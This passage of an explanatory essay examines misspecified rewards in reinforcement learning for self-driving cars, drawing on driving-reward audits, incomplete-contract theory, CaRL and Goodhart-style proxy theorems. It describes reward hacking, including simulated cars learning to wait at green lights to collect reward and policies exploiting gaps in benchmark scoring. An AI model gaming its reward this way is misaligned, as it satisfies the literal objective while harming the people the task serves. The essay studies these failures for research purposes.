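# Incomplete rewards in open-ended tasks, and whether learning among other agents can correct them

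## What is a misspecified reward, and what would correct it?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a machine by scoring its behaviour. A program, the agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over thousands or millions of repetitions, it comes to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. The method has produced champion players of chess and Go, and researchers use it to train simulated cars. The rules of chess define success, but for driving somebody has to write the reward, and whatever that person leaves out does not affect what the agent learns. A car also learns among other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who might supply some of what the reward lacks. Judging whether they can requires defining what a reward does, when it is wrong and what would count as correcting it.

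### What training maximises

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Running a policy from some starting point produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T)$. The reward function $R$ gives a number for each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Chance affects most trajectories (a light turns red, a van pulls out), so a single return is weak evidence of how good a policy is. Training therefore tries to maximise the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$, which is the average over all the trajectories that the policy $\pi$ might produce. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe many learning algorithms as a loop that estimates $J$ for one or more policies, uses the estimate to pick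 a better policy, and repeats. $J$ ranks every possible policy and training looks for policies that rank higher, which is why they hold that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

Suppose a designer gives a simulated taxi 100 points for reaching its destination, and subtracts one point for every second of the trip and 1,000 for a collision. The usual trip lasts a minute, so $G$ is 40. On one trip in ten, there is a deep puddle beside a crowded bus stop. Policy A slows down for the puddle and loses a second, which lowers $G$ to 39 on those trips and $J$ to 39.9. Policy B drives straight through and soaks the people waiting, and its $J$ is 40. Training therefore favors B, although the difference is small and an algorithm may need a long time to detect it. The algorithm is working correctly, but $R$ does not measure whether people get wet, so soaking them does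 not lower the return.

### The written reward and the wanted outcome

The true objective is what the designer and the people at the bus stop want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward the designer wrote is a proxy for it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating the proxy as evidence of the true objective. The designer wrote a reward that produces good behaviour in the training scenes they had in mind, so it is fairly good evidence of what they want in those scenes and poor evidence of what they want in scenes they never considered.

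A proxy can differ from the true objective and do no harm. Doubling every number in the taxi's reward doubles $J$ for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order of preferences that follows from the true objective. For a well-trained agent, it is enough that the proxy and the true objective agree on the best behaviour. If the proxy only swaps the order of two terrible drivers, the error doesn't matter, because a well-trained agent will resemble neither. The taxi's reward fails both tests, assuming that people would give up a second to keep the queue dry.

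*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy reward can be wrong. Suppose the true objective combines a short commute with gentle acceleration, which saves carbon. A proxy may include both terms but misjudge their relative importance, which the paper calls misweighting; one could call the puddle an extreme case, with a weight of zero. A proxy may also use the wrong quantity for the right concept, such as high average speed when the aim is short journeys. Or it may measure the right quantity over too small an area, such as congestion on the motorway but not on the side streets that the traffic moves to. To see what each error does, the researchers trained agents on the proxy and scored them with the true reward. They could do this because they had written both rewards, but outside the laboratory nobody has the true reward.

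Misspecification is a property of the reward, while the behaviour that exploits it is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this behaviour as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. "Reward hacking" usually means the same thing, though *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use that term only for what happens during training.

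A reward can be misspecified for years without anyone seeing an agent exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a reward that worked well enough can fail once training improves. Early in training, the taxi learns to arrive without crashing, and the reward seems adequate. The puddle matters only once the taxi has nothing left to improve except arriving a second sooner.

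Sources disagree about whether some bugs count as misspecification. *AI Safety 101*, a beginner's primer, allows for reward hacking without misspecification, where the reward is designed correctly but the code that computes it has a bug. Krakovna and colleagues define specification more broadly to include the training environment, so for them an agent that exploits a bug in the simulator is also exploiting a misspecified task. Under either definition, a fault in the simulator and a fault in the reward can produce the same bad driving, and researchers have to separate them experimentally before they can attribute the driving to either.

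### Chess and the city street

A designer who hears about the soaked queue can add a term for puddles. In some tasks, the designer can eventually make every such repair the reward needs. Chess has far more positions than anyone could write down, but a few pages of rules generate all of them and determine whether the game is over in each one and who has won. A reward of 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss leaves out nothing that matters in chess.

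In reward design, an environment is open-ended when nobody can list its situations in advance. A city street fits this definition because no fixed set of rules generates what happens there. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, gives the examples of a police officer waving traffic through an intersection and a pedestrian walking fast towards the road while looking at a phone. Other agents are one reason nobody can list these situations, because they respond to the car. If taxis reliably stop for anyone who steps off the kerb, pedestrians may start stepping off sooner, and the designer then has to handle behaviour that did not exist when the taxi's training began.

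Not all definitions of "open-ended" agree with the one used here. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended when its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Products are novel if an observer with any fixed amount of experience would always find some later ones less predictable, and learnable if more experience makes them easier to predict. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies because its successive strategies surprised expert players who could then learn from them, even though Go has clear rules and a clear way to tell who won. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) is closer to the sense used here, since it requires only that something new to the observer always lies ahead.

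Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent can get better at anything. They instead measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and they call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep increasing that amount at a steady rate. An environment with a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ is not open-ended by this definition, because $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ units of information are enough to identify any action, and the amount needed cannot grow beyond that. This definition is more precise than novelty, but it takes the reward as given, so an agent could keep learning to score better on the wrong reward and the environment would still count as open-ended.

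### Other drivers as players

One driver's reward depends on what other drivers do, and game theory classifies games by the form this dependence takes. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, while at the opposite extreme everyone's payoffs rise and fall together. Most driving lies in between, in what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and much other work call mixed-motive games. A driver crossing several lanes of busy traffic needs others to make space, and they will agree only if the driver keeps moving and does not settle in their lane. The economist Thomas Schelling described such a relation as a "mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition", in a passage quoted in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020).

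An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Two drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road have two obvious equilibria: both move to their left, or both move to their right. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), each driver gets 1 in either case, and 0 if they choose differently and collide. A convention is whichever of several workable equilibria a group happens to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reviews the 1969 analysis by the philosopher David Lewis, who stressed that a convention is arbitrary, since another would have served, and that it sustains itself, because if everyone else drives on the right, each driver has reason to do so too.

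Players in a game like this can have conflicting interests and still need to coordinate. Suppose parked vans leave room for one car, and two cars arrive from opposite ends. The driver who goes first gets 2, the driver who waits gets 1, and both get 0 if both go or both wait. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers for two people deciding who should call back after a dropped call.) Either car going first is an equilibrium, but each driver prefers a different one. Without a convention, the drivers might choose at random. If each goes with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing their own probability, and each averages 2/3 of a point. A traffic light that lets each side go first half the time gives each driver an average of 1.5.

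The drivers have more than doubled their payoffs, but the payoffs still measure the same things. If both rewards omit the cyclist squeezed against the vans, the traffic light does not correct that omission.

Self-play is training in which the other agents are copies or earlier versions of the learner. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why it suits two-player zero-sum games. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and in those games no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy, even one the learner has never met. This guarantee doesn't hold when there are several equilibria and the learner has to coordinate with agents it didn't train with. Self-driving cars that train together in simulation may avoid each other perfectly and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they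 enter. Success at board games such as chess, where the score is complete and any equilibrium will do, is therefore poor evidence about driving, where neither condition holds.

### What counts as a correction

A corrective signal is information that moves the learner's behaviour towards the true objective in cases where the proxy reward is missing or wrong.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the information that a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ carries about the true reward $r^*$ by their mutual information, $I(r^*; \hat{r})$. This is roughly the number of bits about people's wishes that the proxy contains. If the designer conveys those wishes in a message of $k$ bits, and the agent builds the proxy from that message alone, then $k \geq I(r^*; \hat{r})$. Further processing cannot extract more about the designer's wishes than the message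 contains. The model treats knowledge of the environment separately, and assumes that the agent knows exactly how its world works and uses that knowledge to maximise $\hat{r}$.

The definition also mentions behaviour because information alone is not enough. The taxi might predict very accurately that the people in the queue will jump back and shout, but $J$ for driving through the puddle would still be 40. The knowledge has to affect what training rewards or how the agent chooses. The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does this by having the agent infer the true objective from the written one and plan cautiously where it remains uncertain.

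A taxi might learn three distinct things on the road. It can learn to pursue its written reward better, for instance by taking a side street that saves four seconds. It can learn to coordinate with other drivers, for instance that in this town the car coming uphill goes first at a gap. And it can learn what people want, for instance that they dislike getting soaked more than being delayed by a second.

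Most of the confusion comes from coordination, which looks like consideration from the outside. When a taxi gives way at the gap, both drivers gain. But the taxi's reward already counted time and collisions, and giving way earns more reward in that town. A fall in collisions is therefore weak evidence that a learner has picked up anything about what people want. An experimenter can learn more by removing the collision penalty to see whether the careful driving continues, or by moving the taxi to a town where the downhill driver goes first. The most informative cases are those like the puddle, where the behaviour that earns the most reward differs from what the people affected want.

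Other people's reactions can sometimes correct an agent's behaviour through the reward as written. Suppose that soaked pedestrians step into the road with probability $p$ and hold the taxi up for ten seconds. Driving through the puddle now returns $40 - 10p$ on average, against 39 for slowing down, so training favours slowing down once $p$ exceeds 0.1. The reward function hasn't changed, because it already counts the seconds lost to the pedestrians. A ten-second delay would lower the return just as much if pedestrians blocked the taxi for keeping to the speed limit, so the delay is corrective only to the extent that their reactions reflect what people want. In a simulator, pedestrians object to being soaked only if somebody has programmed them to or has modelled them on people who do.

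## Why can no one write a complete reward function for driving?

Adding a term for puddles would fix the taxi's reward, and most single omissions are as easy to fix. But Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, work they call excellent in many regards, and found basic faults in nearly all of them. They give four reasons why driving is hard to score. A drive has many qualities that matter, and it matters to many people. Nobody has a rigorous way to tell a good reward from a bad one. Much of the outcome becomes clear only at the end of the trip, which tempts designers to reward something else along the way.

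### Putting numbers on a drive

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a driving reward might have to measure: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside, from cyclists to the climate. Even progress, which looks easiest to measure, is hard to score. The obvious measure is the share of the route completed, but it gives the same average score, 0.5, to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would much rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway. Scoring the difference properly would require knowing why people travel, since a passenger dropped short of a drug store loses far more if they urgently need medicine than if they want a snack.

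The law is harder to put into a reward because its penalties include fines, hours in court and time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. Comfort is even vaguer. Passengers may be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the driver had seen the hazard all along. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for industry standards that define these terms and found none that a reward could readily use. The prevailing comfort standard, for example, measures vibrations that reach the passenger's spine. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort.

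Even with perfect measurements, designers would have to decide whose interests count, and how much. The second saved benefits the taxi's passenger but leaves the people at the bus stop worse off. Manufacturers, regulators and local residents have interests too, and the right balance may vary with the local driving culture, so the same car might need different rewards in different cities.

A designer who has settled all this cannot easily check the result. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure a reward's fit with people's interests. As far as they could tell, designers trained a policy, watched it drive and tried to work out which term might be causing problems. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) partly addresses this with a metric that compares a person's preferences over sets of trajectories with the preferences the reward implies. The metric is only as reliable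 as the preferences people state, and it is not obvious which trajectories to ask about. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an automated car crashed on a fairly empty road with two human drivers, which exposed a flaw in its reward. The experiments showed that scenes that look easy can be more useful for finding such flaws than scenes that look difficult.

A single reward at the end of a half-hour drive gives a learner little information about which of its thousands of actions earned it, so designers add small rewards for things that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Researchers call this reward shaping. The standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should achieve it. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but the designer still has to write the true reward separately.

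### What the audit found

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded heuristics of this kind, including staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. These rewards can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes counts against a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two reported that, as a result of the shaping, its racing car always steered towards the middle of the track, which was partly why it missed the best trajectories.

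Another check compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. In any normal circumstances, people would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, shows how this happens. It gives one point per metre, so driving half of a one-kilometre trip adds 500. It also adds 3 points for reaching 60 km/h, and subtracts 2 for veering fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. The drive that ends in a crash therefore scores about 501 points, while staying parked scores 0.

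Completing the trip would earn 1,003, so a well-trained car still has reason to avoid the crash. The fault matters when the choice is between driving at some risk and not driving at all. People sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, but under these seven rewards even a trip certain to end in a crash halfway would score higher than staying at home.

### How many crashes is a trip worth?

To find out how much risk a reward allows, Knox and colleagues use a test from utility theory. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds. At the indifference point, driving and parking have the same expected return:

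$$G(\text{park}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose that a successful 10 km trip is worth 100, parking is worth 0, and a trip that crashes halfway is worth −100. Then $0 = 100p - 100(1-p)$, so $p$ is one half, which means one successful trip for every crash. The successful trip covers 10 km and the other covers 5 km before the crash. Driving is therefore worth as much as parking for a car that crashes once every 15 km. For other values of $p$, the distance per crash is

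$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times 10\ \text{km}.$$

| Value of a trip that crashes halfway | Distance per crash at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|
| −100 | 15 km |
| −1,000 | 105 km |
| −10,000 | 1,005 km |
| −100,000 | 10,005 km |
| −999,950 | 100,000 km |

A designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes therefore has to value a trip that ends in a crash at almost −1,000,000 points. If the car earned 50 points on the first half of the route before colliding, the penalty for the collision itself has to be exactly 1,000,000 points, while completing the whole trip earns 100.

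Only two of the nine rewards put parking above crashing, and both allowed a great deal of risk. The one for driving through crowds scored driving and parking equally if the car crashed about once per kilometre, and the one for turning at intersections did so at one crash every 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. The crowd reward, the stricter of the two, would score driving as highly as parking even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. Measuring by distance makes the rewards look worse, because the simulated trips were only about 40 m and 20 m long and consisted entirely of difficult driving. But even measured by trips, the intersection reward scores driving and parking equally at about five successful turns per crash.

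Designers have a practical reason to set such low penalties. Suppose a crash is worth −999,950 and a learner now crashes once in a hundred trips. Its expected return is about −9,900 per trip, while a parked car gets 0. The learner will find that parking is better and may never gather the experience it needs to drive safely. *DriveMind* (2025) likewise describes cars that barely moved when the reward only penalised collisions, and cars that drove too cautiously when large safety penalties dominated the reward. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

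All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the reward's terms or weights, and repeated this until they were satisfied. This method catches faults that show up in the trials, but it also fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. If so, a flaw that shows up only with more training will appear after the designer has finished adjusting the reward.

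### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Better habits would have prevented some of these faults, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that others would remain, because a reward function resembles a contract and people usually cannot write complete contracts. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every possible state of the world. An ordinary order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 is incomplete because it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

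Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody foresaw the case. Others concern things that a court could not observe or verify, much as some rewards in machine learning cannot be computed or taught by any known technique. People also leave gaps because working out terms for every rare event seems like more effort than it is worth. Sometimes they leave gaps because they expect to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide, once they know more. Designers do the same when they release a system with a provisional reward that they plan to revise.

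When designers can't measure one outcome, they may also need to weaken the rewards for outcomes they can measure. Economists give the example of a teacher paid by test scores, who has reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to cars. A designer can reward a car for making a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. A strong reward for fast trips gives the car more reason to neglect other drivers, so the designer may do better to make that reward weaker than it could be. This reduces the car's incentive to drive inconsiderately, though it doesn't give the car a reason to be considerate.

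People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for language models, where a reward for helpful answers may teach a model to give long ones.

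The comparison shows why gaps are normal, but not how much harm they do. A gap often does no harm, since most orders for peas are filled without a hurricane. A reward also only has to rank the best behaviour highest, so a designer can leave out many cases without changing what a well-trained car does.

### What more effort could remove

More effort can close the gaps in a reward function that exist only because writing one takes so much work, and AI systems now do some of the drafting. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write candidate rewards for a racing game from text instructions. A second model, which can interpret images, compared the results, and people gave feedback. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result.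 *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), which generates reward code for road driving, assumes that the true reward is hard to obtain and judges each candidate by how often the car completes its task. Automated drafting can improve the reward by that standard, but the completion rate is itself a proxy for good driving.

More effort helps only partly with cases that nobody foresaw. A designer needs to discover the puddle only once, but other road users adapt to the car and keep creating new cases. Better sensors and models can make more outcomes measurable, but they can't help where people lack a precise definition of what to measure. Researchers in Tartu who trained simulated drivers had trouble even defining when one car had "yielded" to another. When a designer deliberately defers a decision because the necessary information won't exist until next year, more work today can't help. The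 designer can wait for the information or release the car and accept the risk.

Disagreement about whose interests count is the hardest of these problems to solve. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that the designer can add them up without arbitrary weights. Governments already do this for some risks, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a trip is worth $20 to its passenger and the only danger is a fatal crash, driving is worthwhile as long as the risk of a death is below one in 580,000.

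This would make the trade-offs explicit and easier to criticise. But if prices come from what people would pay, those with more money have more influence over how the car drives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that markets in general give little weight to people who start with little. They add that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own interests, so people have to decide collectively which values to pursue. A regulator could make that decision for the designer. Inferring the reward from human behaviour would still require someone to choose whose behaviour to use.

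### The case for a short reward

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should write a short reward rather than a very long one. Many earlier systems in the CARLA simulator add up separate rewards for the right speed, position and heading, and hand-written rules calculate what is right at each moment. With one popular reward of this kind, from a system called Roach, some cars learned to wait at green lights. Cars received reward for standing still at a red light, where zero is the correct speed, and lights in CARLA are red most of the time. A car that waited through the short green phase could soon collect more reward with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

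CaRL's reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 if the car follows a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. $T$ is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. Any serious infraction also ends the episode, so the car can't earn points for the rest of the route. The car can earn at most 100 points for a whole route, and it can't earn more by waiting.

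Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards using the same learning algorithm, which improves a policy from batches of experience. They scored the results with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. With batches of 256 samples, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and CaRL's to 21. With batches of 1,024, CaRL's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because training got stuck on a policy of standing still, which earned good rewards for position and heading. Large batches make it practical to train on much more data, and after 300 million samples CaRL reached 64. The best hand-written planner, which used inside information about the test scenarios, scored 73. CaRL also did better than the other learned planners in the comparison on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic.

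These results are good evidence that a complicated reward can hinder learning. But CaRL's reward is more complicated than its formula looks. It has six conditions that end an episode and five soft penalties. One penalty is for distance from the lane centre, a heuristic that Knox and colleagues had counted as shaping. Jaeger and colleagues included it because without it the car learned to drive but ignored the lanes. They had to revise the reward for another simulator, nuPlan, where they allowed half a metre of deviation because cars may need to move over for parked vehicles. They also added a bonus for avoiding serious infractions until the end of the 15-second simulation, because cars otherwise drove aggressively to make quick progress.

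The simulator also covers things that a reward would otherwise have to cover. It gives the car the exact positions of other road users, the lane markings, the state of the traffic lights and the route, and it detects every collision. Its designers decide which situations the car will meet. The CARLA benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues used has seven types of dangerous scenario, such as another car running a red light. No part of its driving score concerns people at a bus stop.

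Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that the best policy under it would also be the best under the driving score. A high score therefore shows that training produced a policy that does well on the benchmark, but not that the benchmark measures the right things. The driving score ignores comfort, for example. CaRL's reward includes it, but CARLA has no human data on comfortable driving, so the researchers set loose limits that allow braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity. In nuPlan, they could base the limits on human drivers, and the braking limit is about 4 m/s². Human drivers do worse than almost all the planners on nuPlan's measure of speed-limit compliance, since people often drive slightly over the limit on purpose. Whether a planner that never does so is better depends on what people want, which can't be determined from the score.

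CaRL's reward also fails the comparison between crashing and parking. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 points for distance and loses 1 for the crash, so its return is 49, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that a car early in training would not learn to avoid driving, and the trained car does hit pedestrians far less often than Roach. It has a reason to avoid collisions because a crash also loses it the points for the rest of the route, but that reason weakens as the trip goes on. Ignoring the discount that most algorithms apply to later rewards, the car loses 51 points by crashing at the halfway mark and only 2 by crashing with 1% of the route left. Staying parked would score higher only if a crash were expected within about the first 1% of the route, because after that the car has earned more than the one-point penalty. The benchmark does not test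 when a car should stay parked, because every trial gives the car a route to drive.

### Where recent systems get their rewards

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a wide variety of reward terms in work that uses CARLA, and many new systems still add up terms chosen by hand. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance and speed. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) rewards a target speed and smooth steering, and gives −10 for an accident. Both also reward keeping to the middle of the lane. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one policy with reward terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and another with nearly a full set of terms. The weight on collisions was 0.5 in the first and 3 in the second,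 so there is little agreement on such numbers even within one project. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) instead rewards the car for staying close to an artificial expert's trajectory, and adds penalties for collisions and leaving the road or route.

Several other systems use a benchmark's score as the reward. *DriveReward* (2026) gives the formula for one such score, which comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM:

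$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. The fraction combines progress ($EP$), a safe time margin before a potential collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a car cannot make up for a serious collision by driving further, as it can under a simple sum. But somebody still chose the weights 5, 5 and 2. The score measures progress along a rule-based planner's route, as *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) explains for a later version, so the planner's choices affect what counts as progress.

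The original score also ignored traffic lights, as *SafeDrive* (2026) points out, and it penalised the car for breaking a rule even where the human driver in the recording had broken it too. The later version adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *Vault* (2026) explains that, for most of the measures, this version doesn't penalise the car for a violation the human also committed in that scene. This makes sense if the human had to cross a line to get past a parked van, but the exemption also applies if the human was careless.

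The choice of reward greatly affects the results. In *HAD* (2026), a system scored 62.6 on the later version of the benchmark after training on a distance-based reward, and 87.8 after training on the original score. Treating the parts of the score as separate rewards raised this to 88.6. But training on something very similar to the test should raise the test score, so the improvement is weak evidence that people would prefer the driving. *DriveReward* tries to cover more of what people want by adding a learned model's scores for following commands and obeying the law.

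*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on human judgement more directly. Its benchmark compares a planned trajectory with up to three others that people have rated, but it checks the car's position only 3 and 5 seconds ahead. The researchers saw that a policy trained on this score could plan an implausible path between those two points without lowering its score. It could also learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest to fit. They kept the original score for evaluation and trained on a version that checks the position every second from 1 to 5 seconds ahead and combines the ratings using weights that the policy cannot influence.

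## What do agents do when the reward leaves something out?

When an agent can earn more reward by giving up something the reward omits, training favours giving it up, as with the taxi at the puddle. The people affected may benefit at first, because they usually also want what the reward measures. Whether they end up worse off depends on how much they valued the omitted thing and how much of it the agent gives up.

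### Trading courtesy for speed

Suppose that a taxi has to divide a budget of 10 between speed, $s$, and courtesy to other road users, $c$, so that $s + c = 10$. People want both, but each extra unit of either matters less to them than the one before. Let the true value be

$$V = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}.$$

The designer can measure speed $s$ but not courtesy, so the proxy reward is $s$ alone. The taxi starts slow and courteous, at $s = 2$.

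| Speed (the proxy reward) | Courtesy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy and the true value rise together until speed reaches 5, so a designer who checked the taxi before then would conclude that the reward works. After that the true value falls, and at $s = 8$ it has returned to its starting value. Each extra unit of speed always adds 1 to the proxy, so the agent has as much reason to go from 9 to 10 as from 2 to 3. Going from 9 to 10 lowers the true value by 0.84, more than three times what people gained between 2 and 5.

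Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* states it as the rule that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Speed is a good measure for taxis with a speed below 5, because the faster ones are better, but training then moves the taxi out of the range where this is true.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with $L$ attributes that people care about and an agent that maximizes a proxy reward based on only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so once they are used up, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose, for example, that the proxy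 includes speed but omits courtesy. If courtesy were above its floor, the agent could give up a little of it for more speed and raise the proxy, so it would not have settled yet.

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without serious harm, because people may care little about it. The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. First, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. The true value then ends up below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designer left out and whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

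Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the true value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true value of 14.1. As the system moves toward this result, the true value rises and then falls. The researchers found the same pattern for every pair of attributes the proxy might include.

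The taxi does not meet the conditions of the second theorem, because courtesy cannot fall below zero and so the true value never drops below 3.16. Neth objects that compactness excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can plainly do harm in such cases. He also points out that the theorem establishes harm only if the floors are low, and that the outcome depends on the starting point. A taxi that started with no speed, at $s = 0$, would begin and end with a true value of 3.16.

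Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every state within the budget that puts that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The taxi at $s = 2$ meets this condition because it has 8 units of courtesy, and the best it can do with none, 3.16, is worse than its present state. Every starting point that uses the whole budget and includes some of both attributes also meets it. The condition is easier to accept than compactness because it only requires people to rank states as better or worse. Like the theorems, it describes where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins.

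In the model, one remedy is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. But the taxi has already used its whole budget, so if it must keep 8 units of courtesy it can't go any faster, and people miss the improvement in true value from 4.24 to 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the list of attributes to leave unchanged is presumably long and partly unknown.

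Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At $s = 2$, a little more speed is worth about 0.35 per unit and a little more courtesy about 0.18, so the designer should reward speed. At $s = 5$ the two are equal and the designer should stop. Neth replies that someone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a weaker rule: stop when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. The designer then needs to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to tell in time. Between $s = 5$ and $s = 6$ the taxi's true value falls by half a percent, which few people at the roadside would notice.

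### Why safe omissions are rare

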